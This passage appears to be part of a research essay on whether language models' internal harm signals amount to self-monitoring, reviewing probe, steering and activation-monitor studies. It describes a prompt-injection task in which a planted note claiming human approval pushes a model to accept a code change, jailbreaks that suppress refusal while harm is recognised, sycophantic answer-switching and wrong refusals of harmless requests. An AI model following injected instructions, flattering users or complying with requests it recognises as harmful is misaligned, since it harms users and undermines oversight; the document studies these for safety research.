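The case for a signal about the model is stronger when the label comes from the model's own reply. Li and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from the activation at the last token of the prompt, whether the reply would be unsafe. It reached an AUROC of 0.983 on Llama and between 0.889 and 0.938 on three other models. On harmful requests alone, the AUROC for Llama was 0.973. Every request in that group was harmful, so the probe could not have reached that score just by recognizing harm.

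These numbers come from a corrected version of the experiment. In the original, the same requests appeared in both the training and test data, and some prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the labels. The new version fixed both problems, although other language models still labeled the replies. A high score among harmful requests could also partly reflect the text, since Llama may refuse requests about weapons more reliably than requests about fraud.

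*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) compares a probe on the activations of reasoning models with several readers of the chain of thought, the long text these models write before they answer. This text can mislead readers. In one example, the model s1.1 writes that a request is illegal and that it shouldn't help, then gives the instructions anyway.

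Chan and colleagues gave five such models harmful prompts from three benchmarks. They cut each chain of thought off after every sentence, had the model answer from that point, and used the benchmark's evaluator to label the answer safe or unsafe. They then took the last-layer activation at the end of the final sentence before the cut, compressed it from thousands of dimensions to 50, and used a linear probe to predict the label from it.

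For the seven-billion-parameter model s1.1 on the StrongReject benchmark, the probe's F1 score was 69. GPT-4.1-nano, reading the chain of thought, scored 52, as did a classifier trained to detect harmful text. A smaller language model trained specifically for the task scored 44, and random guessing in proportion to the labels scored 27. In a smaller test with 60 examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students in computer science. Students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, and reported relying on irrelevant cues such as the length of the text.

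The probe's advantage was less clear for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It still had the highest F1 scores, but on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, text classifiers matched it on one model and scored 61 to its 54 on the other.

The probe could also make predictions early. Its F1 score was about 50 before s1.1 started reasoning and rose steadily to between 75 and 80 by the end. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model may settle on its answer early and spend much of its remaining reasoning elaborating on it. They add that the activations may only correlate with the answers.

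This is better evidence that activations carry information about what the model will do than anything from probes for harmful requests. But the text may contain the same information, and the text-based monitors may have been poor at finding it. GPT-4.1 is good at interpreting text but had little information about how s1.1 behaves, while the model trained on s1.1's behaviour was much worse at interpreting text.

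*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) also provides some evidence that the signal is about the text. Probes for harmful responses did nearly as well when trained on dataset examples pasted into a template as when trained on the model's own messages. This suggests that much of what the probes detect is harmful content, whoever wrote it.

### The same text in a different run

The best comparison would keep the text and the reader the same and remove only the computation that produced the behaviour. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, October 2026) came close to this.

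Their main task concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A model reads an anecdote from an online forum and says whether its author was in the wrong, answering A or B without any written reasoning. In a second run the user adds a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think". Let q₀ be the answer without the hint, q the answer with it, and q* the answer that the hint favours. The label is

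y = 1 if q₀ ≠ q* and q = q*, otherwise 0.

Oldfield and colleagues discard runs in which the model didn't give the hinted answer, so every remaining transcript ends in agreement with the user. The monitor has to predict whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint.

The other task involves prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model retrieves. The model has to accept or reject a proposed code change. A note planted in the material says that a human has already approved the change and tells the model to accept it. The monitor predicts whether the model would have rejected the change without the note.

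The monitors are more powerful than linear probes. Each is an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights that stays off while the model reads and answers. It then switches on and answers a yes-or-no question about what just happened, with access to the stored results of the model's computation at every layer and token. Oldfield and colleagues checked that the monitors can use information that isn't in the text by adding a fixed random vector to a model's activations on some runs and subtracting it on others. The monitors learned to distinguish the two kinds of run.

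They then trained further monitors on three altered versions of each transcript:

- In the paraphrased version, another model rewords the prompt.
- The serialised version keeps every word of the exchange but packs it all into a single user message.
- The system-prompted version keeps the words and the format, and adds an opening message explaining that this is a replay of an earlier conversation.

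The same model processes each version, so its computations differ from those of the original run, but the monitors still have to predict the original behaviour. The table gives their average AUROCs, along with a baseline that uses only how strongly the model preferred its answer to the alternative in the original run.

| Task and model | Answer preference | Paraphrased | Serialised | System-prompted | Original |
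|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Qwen3-14B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Sycophancy, Gemma-4-12B | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Sycophancy, Gemma-4-31B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Prompt injection, Qwen3-14B | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Prompt injection, Gemma-4-12B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

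Monitors with the original computation did best of the four on average in every row, but they never beat the strongest control by more than 0.014. For Gemma-4-12B on the sycophancy task, the margin over the two verbatim controls was too small to distinguish from zero. Prompt injection has only two rows because the larger models nearly always accepted the code or nearly always rejected it.

For some anecdotes, rewording the text changed the answer the model gave without the hint, and so changed the label. All the monitors did worse on these cases, but the advantage of the original computation was often much larger. The AUROC of the answer-preference baseline was as much as 0.275 lower than on the other cases. The model is presumably close to switching answers in these cases, so its behaviour depends on details of the run as well as on what the anecdote means. If activations hold information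 about the model that a rereading can't recover, one would expect to find it in these cases.

The original computation also helped when the monitor saw only the run without the hint and had to predict whether a hint would change the answer. So the monitors weren't just detecting the hint's effect as it happened. Oldfield and colleagues tested this on one model, Qwen3-14B, and don't claim to know what the extra information is.

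The small gap shows that a rerun is nearly as informative as the original, not that the text alone is enough. In every control, the same model reads the text again, so the monitor still benefits from that model's way of processing it. The experiment's labels also record whether a hint or a planted note changed an answer, not whether the text is harmful, and a trained adapter may find information that a linear probe for harm would miss.

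### What could an outsider learn as cheaply?

An outsider with a copy of the model can also rerun it. This matters for the strict test of privileged access that Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. A self-report passes only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less.

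*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) defends a "lightweight" conception of introspection, which requires only that a self-report be accurate and that the state it describes help to cause it. Song and colleagues object with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the reading, and he correctly says that he has a fever. The fever caused his answer, but anyone could have learned of it by reading the thermometer.

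Song and colleagues tested whether language models can report their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. Comşa and Shanahan had described a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then seemed to report correctly whether its temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues repeated this with four models from OpenAI and Google, but varied the request. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's.

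Temperature is unusually hard for a model to report, because the software applies it after the network has finished computing. The setting affects the activations only through the words already chosen. The failure shows that a self-report can look right for the wrong reason, but it is weak evidence about states that are in the activations, such as harm signals.

When a harm signal is easy to decode, it is harder for the model to have privileged knowledge of it. An outsider with the model's weights can run the prompt through the network and apply a linear probe, which for Llama-3.1-8B adds about 4,000 multiplications to the billions that the network performs anyway. Llama's own report on its harm signal would count as privileged only if it were more reliable than this method without using more computation. Experiments by Oldfield and colleagues suggest that there may be little room for Llama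 to do better, since another pass over the same words recovered nearly everything that their monitors could get from the original pass.

One could object that this definition makes self-knowledge depend on other people's equipment. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to illustrate privileged access, because people know that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. They would presumably still know this in the same way if someone invented a cheap, accurate hunger scanner. Song and colleagues accept that their definition won't fit every intuition about extreme cases. They want it to capture what would make introspection useful, and the people overseeing a model learn nothing new from a self-report that is no better than an outside check.

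For the same reason, a harm signal that fails the cost test could still be about the model. Kepecs and colleagues used electrodes to read a confidence signal from a rat's brain, and that signal was still about the rat's own choice.

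## Does the signal come apart from the model's own harm judgements?

Psychologists expect a monitoring signal to vary independently of first-order performance. Experiments on harm signals have found a different separation, between recognizing that a request is harmful and refusing it. Suppose a customs officer finds a knife in a suitcase and lets the traveller through because they are friends. She recognized the danger without acting on it, but we can't infer from this whether she knows which of her searches were careless, which is the kind of knowledge metacognition researchers study.

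### Recognizing harm without refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for the first kind of separation in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They took activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the formatting that follows it.

The experiment used four groups of plain requests, without jailbreaks: harmful ones the model refused, harmless ones it answered, harmless ones it refused, and harmful ones it answered. The model behaved as intended in the first two groups, and the activations for each formed a cluster. The other two groups test whether the activations are arranged by harmfulness or by behaviour. In the first case, a harmful request that the model answered should lie near the harmful requests it refused, and in the second, near the harmless requests it answered.

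Zhao and colleagues found that requests grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction, whether or not the model refused them, and by refusal at the last token of the formatting. They also tried neighbouring tokens, and requests grouped by harmfulness only at the last token of the instruction.

Zhao and colleagues treat a request's position relative to the clusters as the model's "belief", about harmfulness at the first token and about refusal at the second. Jailbreak prompts had low refusal scores overall, but some still had high harmfulness scores. They conclude that some jailbreaks suppress refusal directly, without changing the model's assessment of harm. With the other jailbreaks, the model may have misjudged the requests as harmless.

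To test whether these activations affect behaviour, the researchers defined a harm direction, which runs from the centre of the harmless cluster to the centre of the harmful one, using activations at the end of the instruction. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction to the activations for harmless requests made the models refuse them, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions do different things.

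Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing require different words. They describe what the user wants, ask whether the prompt could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. They use two requests to illustrate the effect of steering.

| Request | Steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Harm direction added | Certainly |
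| Make a cake | Refusal direction added | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Harm direction subtracted | No |
| Make a bomb | Refusal direction added | No |

They think that the harm direction changes how the model perceives the request, and that the refusal direction only brings out words that sound like a refusal.

When the work was presented online, a reader asked what "refusal" meant in this task. The earlier steering experiment counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry". Here the refusal rate seemed to be the share of "No" answers, but a model that says "No" has answered the question rather than declined to answer it. The reader argued that if the refusal direction mostly produces "No", it has failed to produce a refusal, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal at all.

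The researchers confirmed that they had counted "No" answers. They explained that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name for a direction that makes the model produce refusal-like words suited to the context, and agreed that this may be shallower than a true refusal. They said it was an interesting open question whether models have a general concept of declining to answer. If the prompt didn't dictate the two possible answers, they expected the model to sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No".

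This answer weakens one part of the evidence. If the refusal direction produces "No" for a bomb as well as for a cake, the "No" for the cake can't show that the model still judged the cake harmless. The second row of the table is more convincing. "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal, so the harm direction must do something other than make the model refuse.

### A detector made from the harm signal

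Zhao and colleagues used the harm clusters to build a detector named Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its activation is closer to. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate eight-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to flag unsafe text. On harmful prompts that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Latent Guard was also good at recognizing harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

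The persuasion prompts were all harmful, so a detector could score well on them by flagging a lot of requests. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested both detectors on a mix of plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts. With each set to wrongly flag 1% of the harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3 caught 93% of the harmful ones and Latent Guard caught 58%. The harm signal therefore isn't a better detector in general. Its advantage seems to lie in cases where a model recognizes that a request is harmful but complies anyway, and an outside classifier also misses the harm.

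Zhao and colleagues report that the internal signal of harmfulness changed little after further training made the models accept harmful instructions.

### Other evidence for the same separation

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for this separation in a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, instead of its activations. They distinguished four abilities: producing harmful content, refusing a harmful request, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting that it is. They estimated how much harder it would be for the model to produce a set of harmful responses without each weight, then set the most important weights to zero, except those that ordinary tasks also needed.

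Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion, made the models produce far less harmful content, but they could still refuse, explain and detect harm about as well as before. Damaging the weights behind refusal left the ability to produce harmful content intact. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and look for it in patients with brain injuries, because if each of two abilities can survive the loss of the other, neither depends entirely on the other.

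The altered models often refused even to explain or classify harmful requests, so Orgad and colleagues had to prevent refusals before they could see that the other abilities remained. They also stress that the weights they found are necessary but not sufficient for producing harmful content, since a model with only those weights doesn't work at all.

Llorente-Saguer's main study covers 12 small models, with three versions from each of four families: a base version, a version trained to follow instructions, and a version with the refusal mechanism removed. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts separated new harmful prompts from new harmless ones with an average AUROC of 0.982. Within each family, the AUROC for the version that no longer refuses was within 0.003 of the AUROC for the ordinary version, so the signal can't be a by-product of refusing.

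In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the steering results are better evidence for two separate concepts than the angle between the harm and refusal directions is. In Llama 2 the cosine similarity between those directions was only about 0.1, or an angle of about 84°. But two directions for the same concept can also be nearly perpendicular if researchers read the activations in different ways. Llorente-Saguer fitted two directions to the same harmful and harmless prompts, one using the last formatting token and the other using the highest value that each entry of the activation reached anywhere in the prompt. The two directions were about 73° apart on average, although each separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly.

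Together, these experiments are good evidence that models can recognize harm without refusing. But recognizing harm is a first-order judgement, and none of Orgad and colleagues' four abilities is the ability to tell when the model's own detection of harm is wrong.

### Measuring how well a system knows its own errors

Signal detection theory, a statistical framework that psychologists use to study judgements between two options, provides a measure of that ability. It starts with type-1 sensitivity:

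d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A hit is a harmful request that the model judges harmful, and a false alarm is a harmless request that it judges harmful. The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84.

Suppose a model judges 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests and gets 400 of each right. Its hit rate is 0.8 and its false-alarm rate is 0.2, so d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68. If it guessed, the two rates would be equal and d′ would be 0. In theory, d′ also stays the same if the model calls more requests harmful only because its threshold for doing so has dropped, since hits and false alarms rise together.

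Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition* how to apply the same idea to confidence. In a type-2 analysis, a hit is a right judgement made with high confidence, and a false alarm is a wrong judgement made with high confidence. Researchers can vary the boundary between high and low confidence to calculate a type-2 AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right judgement received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

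This measure is flawed because it rises when the system simply gets better at the task. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of somebody who guesses on every trial. This person is right half the time by luck, and introspection could not separate the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. When the evidence is strong, it is easy to be both right and appropriately confident.

In our example, an ideal observer with the model's d′ of 1.68, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind each judgement, would have a type-2 AUROC of about 0.76. If the observer improved to 450 right out of each 500, its d′ would rise to 2.56 and its type-2 AUROC to about 0.86. It would look better at recognising its own errors, although it would be using its evidence no more efficiently than before.

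Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced a correction in 2012. They ask what d′ an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the researchers recorded, and call the answer meta-d′. Since it has the same units as d′, researchers can divide one by the other:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

Suppose our model's confidence separates its right and wrong judgements only as well as that of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.18. Dividing by the model's actual d′ of 1.68 gives an M-ratio of 0.7, which means that 30% of the evidence behind the judgements is missing from the confidence ratings. A ratio of 1 means that nothing was lost. Liu and colleagues explain that a ratio above 1 means confidence reflects information beyond what drives the judgements.

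Servajean and Servajean (2026) measured the M-ratio of GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. After each judgement they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. With at least 10,000 trials for each model and task, the ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, which means the confidence ratings captured most, but not all, of the available information.

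Their results also show why the correction matters. DeepSeek had a higher type-2 AUROC on the first task than Mistral had on the second because the task was easier for it, but its M-ratio was lower. Comparing AUROC alone would therefore wrongly suggest that DeepSeek was better at detecting its own errors. Servajean and Servajean say they make no claim about whether the models have genuine self-monitoring, and none of their tasks involved harm.

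The M-ratio has limits of its own. It assumes bell-shaped distributions of evidence, and recent work has challenged the view that it is fully independent of skill and of overall confidence. It also needs a judgement between two options. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) argues that meta-d′ isn't well defined for open-ended questions, and instead measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once we know the confidence:

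meta-I = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the uncertainty in bits, and I is how much of it confidence removes. Either measure would work for a verdict of harmful or harmless, because that verdict has two options.

### A perfect harm signal and 200 errors

Now suppose the same model's activations contain a perfect harm signal, high for all 500 harmful requests and low for all 500 harmless ones. The model's verdicts are still wrong for 100 requests of each kind.

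| | Model's verdict: harmful | Model's verdict: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (signal high) | 400 right | 100 wrong |
| Harmless request (signal low) | 100 wrong | 400 right |

The signal has a type-1 AUROC of 1. But it is high for half of the 800 right verdicts and half of the 200 wrong ones, so it doesn't help predict whether a verdict is right. Its type-2 AUROC is therefore 0.5, the same as guessing, and its meta-I is 0.

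The result is very different if someone compares the signal with the model's verdict. The two disagree on the 100 harmful requests that the model judged harmless and the 100 harmless requests that it judged harmful, and they agree on all the others. Disagreement therefore identifies all 200 errors with no false alarms. Its type-2 AUROC and meta-I are both 1.

Comparing the signal with the model's verdicts is useful even if the signal is imperfect. If the model gets 200 of 1,000 verdicts wrong, and the signal is right 95% of the time with errors independent of the model's, the signal disagrees with 190 of the wrong verdicts and 40 of the right ones. About 83% of the verdicts it disagrees with are therefore wrong. Real signals would probably do worse, because requests that lead a model to a wrong verdict are likely to cause errors in its signal too.

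If a model's harm signal is more accurate than its verdicts, the model contains information that could reveal its errors. In signal detection terms, a confidence rating that made full use of this information would have an M-ratio above 1. But the information becomes knowledge of an error only when something compares the signal with the verdict.

It also matters which decision the signal is compared with. Zhao and colleagues' cluster experiment compared it with the model's decision whether to refuse, so a mismatch may only mean that the model failed to act on a correct judgement.

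### Who makes the comparison?

In most of the work on harm signals, the experimenter does. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li and colleagues train one probe to predict whether a request is harmful and another to predict whether the model will refuse it, then subtract:

Δ = P(harmful) − P(refuses)

A large positive value suggests a harmful request that the model will answer, and a large negative one suggests a harmless request that it will refuse. This is the comparison from the example, but the researchers' software does the subtraction and the model never receives the result. SafeSwitch's two-stage score also combines separate predictions outside the model.

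A linear probe offers a partial way to check whether the model has made the comparison itself. Let s be 1 if the harm signal is high and 0 if it is low, and let v be 1 if the model's verdict is "harmful" and 0 if it is "harmless". A linear probe can only give each a weight and add them up:

score = a·s + b·v + c

The scores are a + c and b + c for the two kinds of error, and a + b + c and c for the two kinds of right verdict. Both pairs have the same average, and in our example the type-2 AUROC of this score is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights. No weighted sum of the harm signal and the verdict can separate right verdicts from wrong ones, because an error is a disagreement between the two, and a linear probe can't perform the further step needed to detect a disagreement.

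If a linear probe could pick out both kinds of error in a model's harm verdicts, the model's activations would have to contain more than separate representations of the signal and the verdict. The model might already have compared the two, much as Fleming and Daw's second-order observer combines a separate sample of evidence with the answer it has given. A nonlinear probe would be less informative, since it could make the comparison itself.

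The test has to include both harmful requests that the model judged harmless and harmless requests that it judged harmful. Among requests the model judged harmless, every error is a harmful request, so an ordinary harm probe would look like an error detector. Among requests the model judged harmful, the errors are the harmless ones, so the same probe would have to be read in reverse to detect them.

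Even then, the probe may only be detecting how hard a request is to judge. A model's activations may indicate that a request is vague or unusual, and a probe that detects this would predict errors of both kinds without any comparison. Fleming and Lau avoid this problem by assuming that researchers keep difficulty roughly constant, so that differences in accuracy and confidence come from noise inside the observer. Collections of harmful prompts mix blatant requests with subtle ones, so difficulty is an obvious alternative explanation for the probe's predictions.

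*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) reports a case in which activations contain information that the model's verdict doesn't reflect. The researchers trained a linear probe for each of five freely available models on pairs of Python functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed. They then tested the probes on real vulnerabilities of types that weren't in the training data. The probes scored the flawed function higher than the fixed one in 61 to 67% of cases. When asked directly, the models usually gave both functions the same verdict, even if they reasoned in writing first.

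Here too, the experimenters had access to the extra information because they could learn from labelled examples where to look. Nothing in the result suggests that the models compared the signal with their verdicts, and the signal is only modestly better than chance.

### Probes for a model's own errors

A few researchers have trained probes on a model's errors instead of on properties of the text. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, studies errors in next-token prediction, measured by the model's loss. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. A linear probe uses an internal activation to predict whether the loss will be higher than expected from the model's confidence. Confidence is the probability the model gives to its most likely next token, and anyone can read it from the output.

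This control removes much of the apparent signal. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289 when Carmichael controlled for confidence and the overall size of the activation. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed 60% of the correlation on average. So when a probe seems to detect errors, it is mostly detecting uncertainty that the output already shows. In some models, the remaining correlation persists under a stricter control, in which a small neural network first predicts the loss as well as it can from the final layer.

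Carmichael then tested probes trained on Wikipedia text, without further training, on three sets of questions and three models. The probe and the confidence score each flagged the 20% of cases that looked most doubtful by that measure. In seven of the nine combinations of question set and model, the probe alone flagged between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors.

Flagging cases at random would also catch some errors that confidence missed. If confidence catches 40% of the errors, flagging a random 20% of cases will catch about another 12% of them. Carmichael calculated this baseline for next-token prediction in GPT-2, where random flagging would catch an additional 13.0% and the probe caught 14.9%. There is no such baseline for the question sets, so the results there don't establish that the probe beats chance. On fluent false statements, where a warning would be especially valuable, the probe's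 AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57.

The differences between models are more informative. Carmichael compared two Pythia models trained on the same text with similar methods. The model with 1.4 billion parameters ended up better at predicting text than the one with 1 billion. But after controlling for confidence, the correlation between the probe's score and the loss was only 0.106 in the larger model, compared with 0.246 in the smaller one. The larger model had a stronger signal early in training and lost most of it while its predictions continued to improve. This is close to the separation between task skill and information about errors that psychologists look for, though Carmichael cautions that the model may not use the information the probe reads.

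Llama-3.1-8B, the model used in many of the harm experiments, has very little of this error signal. Its correlation was 0.093, compared with 0.313 for Mistral 7B, which has the same number of layers and activations of the same size. The harm and error experiments measure different things, but together they suggest that a model can have an easily readable harm signal without an easily readable error signal.

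Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, look for a different kind of unreliability, using physics problems that contain an irrelevant detail. In one, the model has to calculate the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s in a laboratory with a floor area of 10 m². Three further versions change only the floor area. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules every time, but the probability it gave to that answer fell by almost two-thirds between the first version and the last.

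A problem counts as sensitive if changing the detail lowers the log-probability of the right answer by at least 0.5, which cuts its probability by about 40% or more. Of the 140 labelled problems, half were sensitive for Qwen and 23% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 25 were sensitive for both, so the label depends on the model as well as the text. A linear probe on Qwen's activations before it answered predicted which problems were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.651 for a classifier using only the words of the prompt.

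A much simpler signal, the entropy of Qwen's next-token probabilities, did almost as well. Entropy is high when probability is spread over many tokens. A classifier fitted to it using the same labels reached 0.727. The difference of 0.033 has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the experiment doesn't establish which is better. With only 135 problems, it could have missed a modest advantage in either direction.

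Mishra, Sharma and Kumar also trained a probe to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly. This probe predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.766, slightly better than the probe trained to predict sensitivity, which suggests that both partly detect difficult problems. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the sensitivity probe's performance, because it still reached 0.738 after the researchers removed the part of its score that the correctness probe could explain. Sensitivity also differs from error, as the kinetic energy problem shows. A sensitivity probe predicts when the model's confidence will shift for a bad reason, even if every answer is right.

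These two studies give some support to the idea that models carry information about their own reliability. They also set a demanding standard for the same claim about harm, since a probe would have to predict mistaken harm judgements better than the uncertainty already visible in the model's output does. Carmichael lists the appropriateness of refusals among the targets researchers could test next with this method.

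## Does the model use the signal to control what it does?

A student who suspects that she has misremembered a word can look it up. Similarly, a language model about to misjudge a request could reread it, ask why the user needs the information, hedge, or stop partway through a reply. These actions count as metacognitive control if an estimate of the model's own reliability causes them.

The weakest connection between a signal and behaviour is correlation, as when a model refuses more often if its harm signal is high. A stronger connection is causal influence, where changing the signal changes what the model does. Metacognitive control also requires the model to use the signal as information about its own reliability, so that it checks, hedges, asks or stops because its judgement may be wrong.

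Steering can show that a vector affects a model's output, but not that the model has metacognitive control. The vector might change a signal that the model uses as information about its own state, or it might change the output without the model using any such information. Similarly, someone could stop a car by pushing the needle of the fuel gauge to empty, so that the driver pulls in for petrol, or by blocking the fuel line. The car stops either way, but the driver uses the gauge as information about the car only in the first case.

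The effects of steering can help distinguish a signal that a request is harmful from a signal that the model's verdict may be mistaken. Adding the harm direction makes models refuse, as we would expect from the first kind of signal. Adding the second kind should make the model less likely to refuse requests it has judged harmful and less likely to comply with requests it has judged harmless. The second kind should also rise without any steering when the model is about to make a mistake.

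### Readable signals that don't settle behaviour

Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, studied versions of Llama-3-8B that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. One of these, FlexiDepth, gave harmful replies to 41.7% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 8.3% for the ordinary model. To find out why, Li and Harris trained a linear probe at each layer to detect harmful requests. The probe at layer 16 had an AUROC of 0.946. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probe at layer 20 correctly gave a positive "danger margin", but the model still gave a harmful answer.

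So a high harm signal doesn't guarantee a refusal. The signal could still correlate with refusal, depending on how often the margin was also positive when the model refused. The 62 cases may also overstate the problem for ordinary models, because skipping layers had already made this model much less safe.

Li and Harris then made the model skip a single later layer while it read the prompt. In one example, the model refused to write a fake news report about a government disaster. When it skipped layer 21, it wrote the report, although the layer-16 probe had strongly marked the request as harmful. Such reversals were rare. Skipping a layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six combinations of prompt and layer, and left the refusal in place in 170.

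The researchers also tried to change behaviour through the signal itself. They took the layer-16 activation from a request for a tutorial on exploiting authentication flaws and inserted it into a run where the user asked for a tutorial on repairing them. The model said it was "not capable of providing tutorials", then outlined how to make the repairs anyway. A random vector of the same length didn't have this effect. This is only one pair of prompts, but it suggests that the activation influences refusal in the way one would expect of a judgement about the request.

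The connection between a readable signal and behaviour is even weaker in Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe classifies questions as answerable or unanswerable with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two types). Yet the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions in the same collection, compared with 27.4% of the answerable ones. The signal for "unanswerable" was also stronger on the questions Llama answered than on those it declined.

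Some of this behaviour may be reasonable. The unanswerable questions include subjective and hypothetical ones, which don't necessarily call for "I don't know", and Llama may be right to decline an answerable trivia question if it has never learned the answer. An answerability probe, like a harm probe, therefore detects a property of the question, which is a poor guide to when the model should say it doesn't know.

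### Removing a direction

Even successful steering leaves open whether a model normally relies on the direction. A large enough push along a related direction can change behaviour too. A stricter test is to remove the direction from the activations altogether:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

Here u is the probe's weight vector w, scaled to a length of 1. In the toy example from the first section, h = (1.5, 0.5) and w = (2, −1), so h′ = (0.5, 1) and w·h′ = 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0. This product is 0 for every activation treated this way, so the probe now gives all requests the same score. If the model relied on the direction, its behaviour should change.

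Some directions that pass the steering test fail the removal test. In Gemma-2, subtracting the average activation for one class of prompts from the average for the other gives a direction that predicts refusal and can steer it. But removing this direction raised the refusal rate by three percentage points instead of lowering it. Removing a direction fitted by logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, did lower the rate. For sycophancy in Llama-3, removing the difference-in-averages direction reduced the behavior, while removing the logistic regression direction had no clear effect.

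One likely reason is that the two classes also differ in things like formality or length. An average picks up these differences along with the feature of interest, so removing it may leave most of the relevant information in place. When the experimenter first took out the largest source of variation within each class, removing the resulting direction cut Gemma-2's refusals by 17 points.

The model may still use the information even if removing the direction doesn't change its behaviour, since later layers may reconstruct the information or hold another copy. A change in behaviour would show only that the model relies on the direction for something, and the direction could represent just a first-order judgement of harm.

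### Steering "functional metacognition"

In their work on functional metacognition, Li and colleagues infer metacognition directly from causal influence. They added or subtracted the probe direction for each of six states while a model solved maths problems, and scored the replies. They conclude that the directions affect reasoning as well as style.

Qwen3-14B solved four of 16 problems with the "self-assessed capability" direction suppressed, six with no steering, and seven with the direction enhanced. The paper describes this as a rise in accuracy "from 25% to 44%", but the gain over ordinary behaviour was only one problem. In the 30-billion-parameter model, enhancing the direction reduced the number of correct answers by one. Steering that model for less "computational effort" had a clearer effect, cutting replies from 686 words to 491 while the number of correct answers went from 13 to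 14.

The labels are a bigger problem than the sample size. Li and colleagues got the capability direction by telling the model either that it was a mathematical expert or that it was a small model that often made mistakes. The direction therefore separates two descriptions supplied by the user. It would count as self-assessment only if activation along it were higher on problems the model was likely to solve than on problems it was likely to get wrong, without anyone describing the model's ability.

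The researchers tried to rule out a shortcut by testing the probes on factual questions from a different collection, where average accuracy in the Qwen models was about 80%. But they put the same framing sentences in front of the new questions, so a probe that only detected those sentences would transfer as well. The experiments support the modest claim that a description in the prompt changes activations in ways that can affect the answer, which people who write prompts already rely on.

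### Who closes the loop?

Engineers can add the missing connection between the signal and the model's behaviour. In SafeSwitch, for example, a high score from a probe on the model's activations switches on a separately trained refusal head. The signal then controls behaviour, but it is debatable whether the model is doing the controlling.

A defender of self-monitoring can point out that every monitoring system has parts. The neurons that carry confidence in a monkey's brain are not the neurons that recognize the image, and nobody says this means the monkey isn't monitoring itself. It also shouldn't matter that engineers designed the connection between signal and behavior, since evolution produced the monkey's. Users deal with the model, probe and switch together, and this combined system does detect something about its own processing and change its behavior in response.

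A combined system's abilities don't automatically belong to its parts. Some people with diabetes wear a sensor that measures blood sugar and a pump that releases insulin when the level is high. The person and devices together regulate blood sugar, but the pancreas still doesn't. Likewise, removing the parts that SafeSwitch adds to the model removes the control.

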